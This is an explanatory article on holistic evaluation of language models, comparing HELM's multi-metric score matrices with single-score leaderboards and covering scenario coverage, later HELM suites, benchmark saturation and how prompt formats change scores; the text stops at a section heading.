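# Holistic evaluation of language models: broad multi-metric suites, single-score leaderboards, and what both still miss

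## Single scores, score lists and score matrices

Holistic evaluation of language models means running every model on many tasks under the same conditions and reporting several properties of its behaviour on each task, rather than one overall grade. The best-known example is HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a suite of tests and the software to run them, which Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models released in November 2022. Leaderboards are older and remain more visible. They are public tables that rank models by their test results, usually by a single number.

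A language model is a program that takes in text (the prompt) and generates more text (the completion). Given the words so far, it computes how likely each possible next word is, picks one, and repeats. Many tasks consist of turning one text into another, so the same program can answer questions, summarise news stories or flag abusive comments, and no single task is the natural test of it.

### From one question to a score

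A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced HELM, explains its method with an anatomy question. The model must choose the term for the body's ability to maintain its normal state from anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. The tester puts the question and its lettered options into a prompt, and the model completes it with a letter. D, for homeostasis, scores 1 and any other letter scores 0. The model's accuracy is its average score over all the anatomy questions. Random guessing would give about 0.25.

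A formula like this, which turns a model's outputs into a number, is called a metric, and the same questions can be scored with several. Liang and colleagues sketch what one model's results in anatomy might look like. Its accuracy is 0.571, which falls to 0.551 when the testers disturb the questions with such things as typing errors, and to 0.524 when they make changes such as a switch of dialect. Its calibration error is 0.221, which means that the model's confidence differs from how often it is right by about 22 percentage points on average. Someone who saw only the accuracy would not know that the model's confidence is unreliable.

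### A number, a list, a grid

Many benchmarks yield one headline figure. For an influential reading test, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, had crowdworkers write 107,785 questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer to each question is a stretch of text in the passage. Their strict metric, exact match, is the percentage of answers identical to one that a human gave, ignoring punctuation and articles. The lenient one, F1, gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the human answer is "monsoon trough" and the model offers "movement of the monsoon trough". Leaving out "the", two of the model's four words are right (a precision of 0.5), and it has found both of the words it needed (a recall of 1). F1 combines the two:

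$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

Exact match would score the same answer 0. SQuAD results are usually reported as the average F1 over all questions, which was 51.0% for the best system in the original paper and 86.8% for people. That average combines very uneven scores. On the development questions, the same system scored 72.1% when the answer was a date and 31.2% when it was a verb phrase.

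To test general-purpose models more widely, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) gathered nine English tasks in *GLUE*, including judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is favourable and whether one sentence follows from another. GLUE's website lists each system's score on every task and ranks systems by the unweighted average. This average combines accuracies with correlation coefficients, and it gives a test set of 146 items on what a pronoun refers to the same weight as one of 391,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora.

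Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019), in *SuperGLUE*, kept GLUE's design but replaced most of its tasks with harder ones. They weighted the new benchmark's eight tasks equally because they lacked "a fair criterion" for how much each should count. They needed a new benchmark because the best system had passed the human estimate on GLUE's average, scoring 88.4 by July 2019 against 87.1 for people without special training. But that system beat people on only four of GLUE's nine tasks. On a separate diagnostic set, which tests things like negation and quantifiers, performance was 0.42 on a scale where people reached 0.80.

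Within two years, a model had also passed the human average on SuperGLUE. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) lists Microsoft's DeBERTa at the top with 90.3, against 89.8 for people, but cautions that this does not mean machines had passed people on every task. The caution was needed because, according to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), researchers had by then come to treat the GLUE and SuperGLUE averages as a general measure of the field's progress.

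HELM's results form a score matrix, with scenarios as rows and metrics as columns. A scenario is a use of a model, defined by task, domain and language (for example, answering questions about film scripts in English) and represented by a dataset. In 2022 there were 16 core scenarios and 7 kinds of metric: accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. That makes 112 cells, of which Liang and colleagues could fill 98.

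An invented example on a smaller scale makes the difference plain. All figures run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Scenario | Accuracy: A | Accuracy: B | With typing errors: A | With typing errors: B | Calibration: A | Calibration: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 90 | 74 | 62 | 71 | 58 | 77 |
| Sentiment analysis | 92 | 80 | 70 | 75 | 60 | 73 |
| Toxicity detection | 76 | 60 | 58 | 55 | 64 | 65 |

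Each model's nine cells average exactly 70, so the two would tie on a leaderboard. They differ in every cell, though, and the choice is easy for a buyer who knows what the model is for. Model A suits a website that moderates comments, because it is 16 points more accurate at spotting toxic ones. Model B suits a help desk whose customers type in a hurry, because typing errors lower A's question-answering score by 28 points and B's by only 3. B's better calibration would also help the help desk's staff decide which cases to hand to a person.

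Real models can be just as uneven. In HELM's 2022 results, Meta's OPT (175B) was among the most accurate models over all the scenarios, but it scored 50.1% on deciding whether a comment was toxic, about the same as random guessing.

### The argument from the user's utility

The fullest case against the single score uses the economic concept of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, treat practitioners as consumers of models. They also treat the leaderboard as a consumer, an approach they admit is unorthodox, and its utility depends only on a model's rank. This gives them two utility functions to compare, and where they differ, the ranking is a poor measure of what practitioners need.

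The argument assumes little about either utility function. Leaderboard utility never falls when a model's rank improves, and a practitioner's utility never falls when a model gets more accurate, smaller or faster with everything else held constant. Practitioners value these improvements differently, so one may prefer BERT-Large, a Google model, at 95% accuracy, while another prefers the smaller BERT-Base at 90%.

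Practitioners and leaderboards have different utility functions even for accuracy. A practitioner can benefit from any gain, but a leaderboard rewards a gain only if it moves the model past a rival, so leaderboard utility rises in steps. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which a model that counts short word sequences reaches 78%, an older type of neural network 81% and a large BERT-based model 92%. Many users would welcome a lightweight model that reaches 85%, but it would rank second, just as it would at 82%, so there is little incentive to build it. They point to SNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs, where most of the submitted models were large and scored above 85%.

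Typical rankings also give no weight to a model's size, energy use or response time. A model can therefore rank first and be useless to someone who cannot run it. In 2020, for example, OpenAI's GPT-3 held the best results on several tasks, but it was too large for researchers to reproduce in full, and outsiders could reach it only through a restricted service. Leaving these factors out hurts people with small budgets most.

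A model also gains no rank for strengths that the test data don't measure, such as coping well with unfamiliar text or treating its worst-served group of users better than its rivals do. Systems that did well on SQuAD could not reliably decline to answer when the passage held no answer, so a second version of SQuAD added questions to test for that.

People already build efficient models without help from the ranking, as Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge. Their example is DistilBERT, which is 40% smaller and 60% faster than BERT, the model it derives from, and keeps 97% of its language understanding. They argue that users' need for efficiency motivates this work, and that more people would build such models if the ranking rewarded efficiency too. That last claim is plausible, but the paper is an opinion piece that measures nobody's utility and does not demonstrate it. *A Discussion on Building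 Practical NLP Leaderboards* (Santy and Bhattacharya, 2021) does offer anecdotal support, noting that the makers of ALBERT, a model designed to be small and efficient, also released a much larger version to compete on the leaderboard.

If every user has a different utility function, no ranking can suit them all. Santy and Bhattacharya show how much needs can differ even among users of a single technology, machine translation. On a phone, the model has to be small and use little energy. For live subtitles, speed matters most, and the text must not keep changing as the speaker goes on. In a legal hearing, an unsure system should give no translation rather than a misleading one.

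As a remedy, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky propose that leaderboards should require figures for size, speed and energy use, and should let each reader set the weights and re-sort the table. For a group with a shared purpose, such as programmers of multiplayer games, one could estimate a common utility function by asking what they would pay to cut the delay from 200 milliseconds to 100. One could also infer it from the models they already use, although developers seldom publish usage figures.

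In *Dynaboard*, Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) built a leaderboard of this kind. By default, half of a model's score comes from its performance on the task and the rest comes equally from speed, memory use, fairness and robustness. In sentiment analysis, the default weights put T5, a large Google model, third of seven. When they divided the weight among accuracy, speed and memory instead, FastText, a much simpler program, came third. FastText scored about 20 points lower than T5 on the task but ran more than four times as fast and used less than a fifth of the memory.

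Their results also show that a total can mislead even when it combines several metrics, so readers still need to check the individual scores. Under the default weights, FastText ranked below a dummy model that gives the same answer every time, even though the dummy's task score was 17 points lower. The dummy scored a perfect 100 for both fairness and robustness because its answer never changes when a tester swaps a name or adds a typing error.

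### What a single number is good for

People still have to choose a model, which is hard to do from 112 cells per model. Liang and colleagues warn that their volume of results could overload a reader. The grid also doesn't rank the models, because one model is almost always better in some cells and its rival in others, so calling either one better means deciding which cells matter. Liang and colleagues doubt that any formula for combining the cells could satisfy everyone, and they left the search for one to later work. They still call single-number metrics "useful practical tools" and compare them to gross domestic product and calorie counts, which drastically simplify an economy or a diet but help people make decisions.

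A shared score also focuses effort. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that leaderboards have been remarkably successful at producing more accurate models. Still, a measure tends to become less useful when everyone optimizes for it (Goodhart's law).

Recent evidence on how people read rankings is thin but fits this picture. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers, recruited through one Canadian university department and its contacts. They report that all eight distrusted leaderboards but still treated them as a rough guide; one described a ranking as a way to limit the search. The detailed counts suggest that the claim about using leaderboards as a guide is overstated. Five of the eight had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand, only three described using them to filter candidates, and seven relied mainly on colleagues'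 recommendations. Seven wanted to see what each model costs and five wanted scores broken down by task, close to what Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had asked for six years earlier.

The interviews also give some reason to doubt that a single score is easy to interpret. One participant said of MMLU, the 57-subject exam that includes the anatomy question, "I do not understand what it means if MMLU is 68% or 72%."

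### HELM's three principles

Single scores and score matrices allow a fair comparison only if the models have been run on the same tests, and in 2022 they usually had not been. Liang and colleagues found 405 datasets in the published evaluations of more than 40 language models. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model had no evaluation dataset in common, and several commercial models had no public results. On average, earlier work had tested a model on 17.9% of what became HELM's sixteen core scenarios, or about three of them.

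That count was higher because it included later papers by other people and any method of testing, but it was also limited by the use of HELM's own list, since several scenarios on it had no earlier results for any of the models. The 17.9% is therefore better evidence of how little the testing overlapped than of how little testing there had been. Even when models had been tested on the same scenario, the results were not always comparable. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, some papers reported accuracy after training the model specially for the task, and others after only prompting it.

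HELM's design follows three principles, which *Language Models are Changing AI* (Bommasani, Liang and Lee) also explains for general readers. One is to aim for broad coverage and acknowledge the gaps. Earlier suites were collections of datasets, and readers could not see what their makers had left out. The Stanford team first mapped out the possible uses of a model and the properties people want from it, then chose which to test, so that readers could see what was missing. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that the first version covered only English, left out tasks such as copywriting and had no metrics for how people and models interact.

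Another principle is to apply many metrics to each scenario. Testers had usually measured accuracy on one dataset and, for instance, toxicity on a separate one made for that purpose. To find out whether the model that writes the best summaries also writes the most offensive ones, testers have to measure both properties in the same scenario.

The remaining principle is to test every model under the same conditions, with the same scenarios as far as possible and the same prompting method, which includes five worked examples. The aim is to evaluate the language model itself, not how skillfully someone has adapted it to one task.

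Under these conditions, Liang and colleagues tested 30 models from 12 organisations and raised average coverage of the core scenarios from 17.9% to 96.0%. Technical problems with particular models account for the missing 4%. The tests took 4,939 runs, about 12 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), $38,001 in fees for commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. A grid of scores is slow to read and expensive to fill, and it goes out of date as soon as developers release new models.

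In 2026 the public record of benchmark scores is patchy again. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) compiles a matrix of 84 models and 133 benchmarks from scores available in May 2026, and 23.3% of its cells are filled. Most of those scores come from the models' own developers. The percentage is not comparable with HELM's 17.9%, because the lists of tests differ, but the cause of the gaps looks similar. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), leading developers still have no common set of benchmarks, and each publishes the results that favor its own model. Sometimes two developers report scores on the same benchmark but have run it with different testing software.

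## Which tasks a suite covers and which it leaves out

People use language models for more tasks than any suite can test, so the makers of a suite have to choose. If they leave a task out, a model's weakness at it stays hidden, however many metrics they apply to the rest. HELM's choices are easy to examine because Liang and colleagues documented how they listed what a model might do and why they then cut the list down. Most of the suite's gaps come from one of these two steps.

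### Listing what a model might do

Liang and colleagues describe a scenario as a combination of task, domain and language. Their examples include answering questions about clinical notes in English and detecting toxic tweets from Egypt in Arabic, but HELM tested neither of these in 2022.

Liang and colleagues based their list of tasks on the programme of the 2022 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a major conference on language processing. For each of the programme's 22 tracks, they listed the tasks that researchers in that area usually study. Under summarisation they listed summarisation and sentence compression, and under syntax they listed parsing and grammatical error correction, among others. They listed no tasks for five tracks, including "NLP Applications". They concede that deciding which tasks were standard was partly subjective.

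A conference programme shows what researchers study, which differs from what customers do with a model. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this and reprint a page of suggested uses from OpenAI's website, most of them new to the field. They add that nobody could write a complete list, because people think of some uses only after seeing the technology. But starting from a conference programme still affected which tasks they considered. For text generation, their table lists only data-to-text generation, such as turning football match statistics into a report. It doesn't include writing stories, advertisements or emails, so these tasks were missing before the team had cut anything.

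The team described each domain by the kind of text (news, fiction, social media), when it was written, and who wrote it or whom it is about. They left out where the text comes from and whether it was typed, handwritten or spoken. They did not list every domain, which they found harder than listing tasks, and instead aimed for variety when choosing datasets.

"Holistic Evaluation of Language Models" does not list the world's languages, which number more than 6,000. Researchers have worked mostly on a few, such as English and Chinese. Fula, a West African language, has over 65 million speakers but almost no datasets. Most of the models in the study worked mainly in English, so the study tested all of them only in English, even BLOOM, which was trained on many languages. The tests covered African American English and the varieties of English spoken in different countries.

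### Cutting the list

Testing every combination of task and domain would have cost too much, so the team aimed to cover tasks, domains and varieties of English separately. With six tasks and ten domains, it would take 60 scenarios to test every pairing, but as few as ten to include each task and each domain at least once. Separate coverage can miss cases where a model does well at a task in one domain and badly in another. Liang and colleagues give the example of detecting toxicity in text by members of marginalised groups.

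Liang and colleagues then removed tasks they considered unsuitable for English-only text models, which cut machine translation and tasks that involve images or speech. In a footnote, they note that earlier work had obtained meaningful results from such models in other languages. The argument was weaker for BLOOM, GLM and YaLM, which the same footnote lists as having trained on a good deal of non-English text. They expected purpose-built multilingual systems to do better and left the testing for later.

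Next, Liang and colleagues kept only tasks they judged to be user-facing, on the grounds that these affect society most directly. This excluded tasks that mainly serve as steps inside larger systems, such as labelling parts of speech, finding names in a text and parsing sentences. It also excluded natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which had been a staple of GLUE. They stress that they don't consider the excluded tasks less important. However, it is hard to see a clear line between the tasks they kept and those they dropped. Grammar correction and text simplification are on the original list and seem at least as user-facing as sentiment analysis, but of the three, they kept only sentiment analysis.

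Although dialogue is plainly user-facing, the HELM team left it to a companion study of interactive tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT later in the month HELM came out, and conversation soon became the main way people used language models.

### The sixteen core scenarios

Five task types remained, and the team added a sixth, miscellaneous text classification, to represent the many smaller classification tasks that no conference track covers. They then chose datasets for each type.

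| Task type | Core scenarios | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | NaturalQuestions (with the source passage), NaturalQuestions (without it), NarrativeQA, QuAC, BoolQ, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TruthfulQA, MMLU | Answer questions about web searches, stories, science, everyday situations and academic subjects |
| Information retrieval | MS MARCO (regular), MS MARCO (TREC) | Judge which web passages answer a search query |
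| Summarisation | CNN/DailyMail, XSUM | Summarise a news article |
| Sentiment analysis | IMDB | Decide whether a film review is favourable |
| Toxicity detection | CivilComments | Decide whether a comment on a news site is toxic |
| Miscellaneous classification | RAFT | Sort texts in 11 practical tasks, such as matching a bank customer's query to one of 77 categories |

Nine of the sixteen scenarios are question answering. If every scenario counts equally toward a total score, question answering makes up 56% of it and sentiment analysis 6%. These weights follow from how many datasets the team chose for each task, not from a judgement about how much each task matters to users. The team used several question-answering datasets to cover different subjects and skills. NarrativeQA, for example, covers books and film scripts, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.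 The team included only one sentiment analysis dataset because they lacked the engineering time to add more.

The team also chose datasets based on what they wanted to measure. They picked IMDB because it comes with a contrast set, a collection of reviews edited slightly to change the right answer. They picked CivilComments because it records which social groups a comment mentions, which lets them compare accuracy between groups. The two summarisation datasets were the ones researchers had studied most for faithfulness, meaning whether the article supports everything in the summary. These are good reasons, but they don't make a dataset typical of its task. Both summarisation datasets consist of news, and Liang and colleagues urge others to add fields where people need summaries more.

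A scenario's name can also make its coverage seem broader than it was. HELM used only five of MMLU's 57 subjects: abstract algebra, chemistry, computer security, econometrics and US foreign policy. Liang and colleagues explain their method with a question from anatomy, a subject they did not include.

### The seven targeted evaluations

The core scenarios stand for uses of a model. To study particular skills and risks, the team added 26 more scenarios in seven groups, which they call targeted evaluations:

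- **Language:** predicting text from varied sources, including tweets and the English of different countries, and telling grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.
- **Knowledge:** recalling facts, as in WikiFact, a scenario new to HELM.
- **Reasoning:** solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K) and artificial puzzles, among other tasks.
- **Memorisation and copyright:** whether a model reproduces long passages of protected text, such as popular books.
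- **Disinformation:** writing headlines that support a given claim, or messages that urge people to act.
- **Bias:** answering questions that invite social stereotypes (BBQ).
- **Toxicity:** continuing prompts that may lead to offensive text (RealToxicityPrompts and BOLD).

The full suite thus had 42 scenarios, and 21 of them were new to mainstream testing of language models.

The 2022 results show how much a comparison can depend on the choice of tasks. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model and TNLG v2, a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and NVIDIA, had similar accuracy on most scenarios. But TNLG v2 was well ahead on factual recall, with 38.5% against 28.7% on NaturalQuestions without the source passage and 34.3% against 22.3% on WikiFact. A suite with few tests of factual recall would have made the two look roughly equal.

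OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the most accurate model over the core scenarios, but code-davinci-002, another OpenAI model made for programming, beat it on the reasoning benchmark GSM8K, 52.1% to 35.0%. No other model scored above 16% on GSM8K.

Other weaknesses would have gone unseen without the targeted evaluations. Meta's OPT (175B) was the best of all the models at predicting tweets, but it scored 1.506 bits per byte on tweets in White English and 2.114 on tweets in African American English (lower is better). Toxic output was rare in the core scenarios, but all the models produced much more of it when the prompt was toxic.

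### BIG-bench and the case for collecting tasks

BIG-bench, which appeared a few months before HELM, instead relied on contributions. Its organisers invited researchers to submit tasks they believed to be beyond the models of the time, and about 450 authors supplied more than 200. The tasks range from finding checkmate in one move to guessing a film's title from a row of emoji.

Liang and colleagues object to collections such as BIG-bench because readers cannot see what is missing. HELM's top-down method at least lets readers see that the team listed translation and then removed it.

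Planning a suite from a map of tasks, as HELM did, has a real but limited advantage. HELM's map was drawn from the tracks of one conference and had no place for stories or emails. An open call can bring in tasks that no conference track covers. Planning also could not create missing data. For example, Liang and colleagues knew that they lacked scenarios with text by elderly speakers, but hardly any such datasets existed. A contributed collection is therefore a good source of unexpected tests, though a map makes it easier to see what a total score leaves out.

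### The list of gaps and what later filled them

HELM's paper includes a list of scenarios that its makers wanted but did not have. Among the tasks are copywriting, stories and email, among the domains clinical, financial and educational text, and among the languages nearly everything except English. Stanford filled some of these gaps over the following years, mostly by building separate suites with the same software. The software's home page, Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, lists suites for image generation, for models that combine vision and language, and for audio. It also mentions leaderboards for medicine and finance. (CRFM is the Center for Research on Foundation Models.)

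Medicine shows what a dedicated suite can add. Stanford first borrowed a set of questions from the US medical licensing exams. MedHELM, which followed in 2025, started from the work clinicians do. With the help of 29 clinicians, its makers drew up a taxonomy of 121 tasks in five categories: supporting clinical decisions, writing notes, communicating with patients, assisting research, and administration. They divided the categories into 22 subcategories and assembled 35 benchmarks, about half of them new, so that every subcategory had at least one.

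The suite's first evaluation covered nine models. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did best, winning 66% of its comparisons with the others. The models generally scored higher on writing notes and communicating with patients than on supporting clinical decisions or administration. The benchmarks use different metrics, so part of that difference may come from the scoring. Still, a licensing exam could not show any weakness in administration, because it has no administrative tasks.

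Language coverage grew one language at a time, with separate leaderboards for Chinese, Thai and, in December 2025, Arabic. *HELM Arabic* (Mai, Taleb and Elhagry, 2025) combines seven existing benchmarks. Four consist of school exams, Arabic grammar tests or a human translation of MMLU, and another consists of multiple-choice questions made from older datasets. One covers safety, and one requires open-ended answers based on a passage. None tests whether a model can summarise an article or write a letter in Arabic, so the leaderboard adds a language to HELM but covers fewer kinds of task than HELM did in English.

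The Arabic results also need some caution. Stanford produced the leaderboard with Arabic.AI, which has an obvious interest in the outcome. The company's LLM-X model came first overall and on six of the seven benchmarks. Mai and colleagues publish all the prompts and responses, so outsiders can check the scores. They also left out every model whose step-by-step "thinking" mode cannot be switched off, so the ranking omits some of the reasoning models of the time.

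### HELM Lite: cheaper and mostly short answers

Stanford also replaced the general suite itself. In December 2023, Liang, Mai and colleagues, in *HELM Lite*, described the original as "quite heavyweight" and introduced a smaller one. It has nine named scenarios:

- NarrativeQA, NaturalQuestions (again with and without the source passage), OpenBookQA and MMLU, all from the original core.
- GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.
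- MedQA, the medical licensing questions.
- LegalBench, which tests legal interpretation.
- WMT14, which asks for translations of sentences into English.

Only five of the sixteen core scenarios remained, counting the two versions of NaturalQuestions separately, and all five test question answering. Retrieval, summarisation, sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and RAFT were dropped.

The announcement gives a specific reason for only one of these cuts. MS MARCO was very expensive to run, because the model has to judge each candidate passage for a query in a separate request. The team also saved by running each test with one selection of worked examples instead of three, and by dropping most of the metrics other than accuracy. Difficulty with scoring may explain some of the other cuts. The team writes that generated text is hard to score in general, but that simple metrics still mean something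 when answers are short. That would be a reason to avoid summaries, but it would not explain why the team dropped sentiment analysis and toxicity detection, where the answer is a single label.

In exchange, HELM Lite added law, medicine and translation, which the English-only filter had removed. Its coverage of each is thin. It uses five of LegalBench's 162 tasks. Its translation tasks all run into English, from Czech, German, French, Hindi and Russian, so they don't test whether a model can write in those languages.

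The team also listed safety, dialogue, images, and open-ended instruction-following tasks as still missing. A separate suite covered safety. By then, assistants such as ChatGPT had been in wide use for a year, but Stanford's best-known general suite still had no test of conversation with a user.

### HELM Capabilities: one test per ability

The next general suite, HELM Capabilities, included one. Stanford CRFM (2025) introduced the suite in March 2025, and it starts from abilities instead of uses. For each ability, the team chose one scenario from the published literature based on whether the best models had already saturated it, how recent it was, and its quality, judged by clarity, adoption and reproducibility.

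| Ability | Scenario | Released | Items available | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | about 12,000 | Answer harder multiple-choice questions in the style of MMLU |
| Reasoning | GPQA | November 2023 | 448 | Answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions |
| Instruction following | IFEval | November 2023 | 541 | Obey instructions that a program can check |
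| Dialogue | WildBench | June 2024 | 1,024 | Reply to a user's request, sometimes after earlier turns |
| Mathematical reasoning | Omni-MATH | October 2024 | 4,428 | Solve problems at the level of mathematical olympiads |

The team tested 22 models on five scenarios, using at most 1,000 items from each. Three of the scenarios require free-text answers, a clear change from HELM Lite, and LLM judges (language models that grade other models' outputs) score two of those three.

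This reversed HELM's original plan. In 2022, the core consisted of tasks that someone might want done, while knowledge and reasoning were covered by the targeted evaluations. HELM Capabilities tests only general abilities, which makes models easier to compare at a glance but makes it harder for a buyer to find a score that matches a particular job. It also drops HELM Lite's law, medicine and translation scenarios, so readers who want those have to look at older or more specialised leaderboards.

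With one scenario per ability, the meaning of each score also depends heavily on construct validity, the degree to which a scenario measures the ability it is named for. The suite tests "reasoning" with 448 multiple-choice questions and "instruction following" with instructions that a program can verify. An example in the announcement shows the limits of program-verified instructions. The prompt asked for a short blog post about a trip to Japan in fewer than 300 words. The best model on IFEval failed because it wrote 316 words, though a dull post of 290 words would have passed.

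WildBench brought writing tasks back. One of its requests is for a marketing proposal for a property company's website, the kind of copywriting that HELM had listed as missing. But a single dialogue score covers these requests and all the others, so it doesn't show which model writes the best advertisements.

HELM Capabilities shares no scenario with the 2022 suite or with HELM Lite. Choosing recent and unsaturated tests keeps a leaderboard informative about new models, but it leaves no continuous record of progress on the same tasks. For example, readers can't use these suites to find out how much better a 2025 model is at summarising news than a 2022 model, because the later suites dropped that task.

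### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Suppose two models score 96% and 97% on a test of 1,000 questions. They differ by only ten correct answers, and either score would typically change by half a point or more on a new set of 1,000 similar questions. If some of the official answers are wrong, as they are in many datasets, a perfect model can't score 100%, and the last few points may measure agreement with the errors.

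Saturation has to be judged task by task, because a single leaderboard can contain both saturated and difficult tests. In September 2025, Stanford CRFM published results for models, now old, that accept very long inputs. It used 100 items for each of five tasks. In one task, a model reads a whole novel and answers a multiple-choice question about the plot. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got 97% of these right, which left little room for a better model to score higher. In another, the model has to find and repeat one item from a long conversation, such as the sixth riddle about cars. The best score was 0.256 out of 1, although an ordinary computer program could do the task easily.

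Makers of suites can respond by making the test harder. SuperGLUE replaced GLUE with harder tasks, and MMLU-Pro replaced MMLU in Stanford's general suite. Many MMLU-Pro questions have ten answer options instead of four, which lowers the expected score from guessing on those questions from 25% to 10% and leaves more of the scale for measuring knowledge.

A suite that always moves to harder tests leaves out easy tasks that can still matter to users. A shop that sorts customer reviews needs to know whether a small, cheap model is good enough, and it can't learn that from scores on olympiad problems. High scores can also hide weaknesses. Many of the models that Liang and colleagues tested in 2022 were accurate on the IMDB film reviews, but the accuracy of GLM (130B), one of the best, dropped by more than 8% on a contrast set of slightly edited reviews. Retiring the dataset once scores were high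 would have saved money, but it would also have removed the test that revealed this weakness.

### Retired and frozen suites

Some leaderboards close altogether. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard for models whose weights anyone can download. Its simplicity inspired HELM Lite. In June 2024 Hugging Face replaced the original benchmarks with harder ones because the best models' scores had bunched near the top. It closed the leaderboard to submissions in March 2025, after 4,576 models.

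HELM lasted longer. It went into maintenance mode on 1 June 2026. Under its *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers look after the software as their time allows. The code and leaderboards stay online, but the maintainers no longer add new evaluations to the leaderboards, develop new features or support research collaborations.

Under the policy, Stanford has stopped running new models itself and adding them to a shared public table, so a buyer comparing models released after June 2026 will not find them there. Anyone can still run HELM on new models and publish the results, and volunteers still accept code for notable models and scenarios.

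Even the old results will become harder to reproduce. The policy warns that scenarios may break as companies change their interfaces or withdraw models. This affects the graders as well as the models under test. In HELM Capabilities, the WildBench score is an average over three judges, which are fixed versions of GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If a company withdraws one of them, people can still inspect the stored prompts and responses, but nobody can score a new model in quite the same way.

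Epoch AI, a research group, maintains another broad comparison, a capabilities index that combines scores from many benchmarks. It includes DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was released on 24 April 2026. The index puts recent models on one scale by giving each a single overall score, so someone choosing a model to moderate comments or answer patients' questions still has to look elsewhere for tests of those jobs.

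## Testing every model under the same conditions

A language model only continues text, so testing one requires turning each test item into a prompt and then reading an answer out of the continuation. HELM calls this procedure adaptation and keeps it the same for all 30 models. Some seemingly trivial details of the procedure can change a score by 50 points.

### One question, from dataset to score

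HELM's software takes the anatomy question from the dataset and builds a prompt around it. The prompt opens with the instruction "The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about anatomy." Five worked examples follow, each with a question, lettered options and the right letter. The test question comes last, in the same layout, and the prompt ends with "Answer:" so that the natural continuation is a letter.

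The worked examples come from a separate training set. The software picks them at random, but in classification tasks it makes sure that the most common labels appear. Liang and colleagues used the same five examples for every question in a run, whereas Brown and colleagues drew new ones for each question when they tested GPT-3. Drawing new examples each time averages out the effect of a lucky or unlucky selection, but a real user with only five examples can't do this.

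The tester also has to set how the model picks its words. HELM sets the temperature, which controls randomness, to 0 for short answers, so the model always outputs the most probable next token. It allows a single token for the anatomy question, and the software compares that output with the correct letter, D. A model that began "The answer is D" would earn 0, because the limit would cut it off after "The". For summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, HELM sets the temperature to 0.3 and the limit to 128 tokens.

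HELM uses up to 1,000 items per scenario and runs each test with three randomly chosen sets of worked examples. The prompts are deliberately plain because Liang and colleagues regard a prompt as something a user types. They did not search for wording that would raise a model's score.

### Two ways to pose a multiple-choice question

The anatomy prompt shows all four options together. The tester can instead score each option separately by adding it (for example, "Anabolism") to the question and having the model compute how probable that continuation is. The most probable option counts as the model's answer. Some phrases are probable in any context, so a variant of this method adjusts for how probable each option is on its own.

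Liang and colleagues tried all three methods on six models. The table shows some of the results for Meta's OPT (175B) and Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model.

| Method | OPT on HellaSwag | OPT on OpenBookQA | Anthropic's model on OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All options together | 30.2% | 30.9% | 69.6% |
| Each option separately | 79.1% | 44.6% | 44.4% |
| Separately, with adjustment | 54.8% | 58.6% | 55.8% |

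In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most likely ending for a short text. OPT is one of the most accurate models when each ending is scored in a separate prompt, but it is barely better than random guessing when one prompt lists all the endings. Scoring each ending as a continuation is close to the text prediction the model does anyway. The layout may not explain the whole gap, because the prompt with all the endings included five worked examples and the separate prompts had none.

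The OpenBookQA results are a bigger problem for ranking the two models. They are level when each answer option is scored separately. Anthropic's model leads by 39 points when the options are presented together, and by 11 when each model is tested with the method that suits it best.

Separate scoring also takes one request per option and requires the model's probabilities. These were unavailable for five of the 30 models, so those models have no HellaSwag score.

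### How much the prompt matters

The choice of worked examples usually made little difference. For 24 of the 28 models in this comparison, the median gap between the best and worst of the three draws was below 0.03. NaturalQuestions with the source passage was an exception. The largest of OpenAI's original GPT-3 models, davinci, had F1 scores of 0.376, 0.611 and 0.636 there when only the worked examples changed.

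The team also varied the number of examples in the prompt from 0 to 16. Going from none to one helped every model, including some that had scored 0% without any, but adding more did not help consistently. When summarizing CNN and Daily Mail articles, however, almost all the models did better with no example, perhaps because the human-written summaries in that dataset are poor examples.

Finally, the team changed the instructions and the labels around the question, in ways they describe as fairly arbitrary. They left out the commercial models to save money. With one format, Anthropic's model scored 67.3% on NaturalQuestions with the passage included, but BLOOM fell from about 60% to 8.5%. GLM (130B) did best on all four scenarios when the prompt introduced it as an expert AI assistant. These cases show how badly a standard prompt can fail, but they don't show the typical effect because they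 are the most striking of many.

Later work found the same problem on a larger scale. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Mizrahi and colleagues, who tested 20 models on 39 tasks and found that paraphrasing the instructions changed the models' ranking as well as their scores.

### Wrong answers and misread answers
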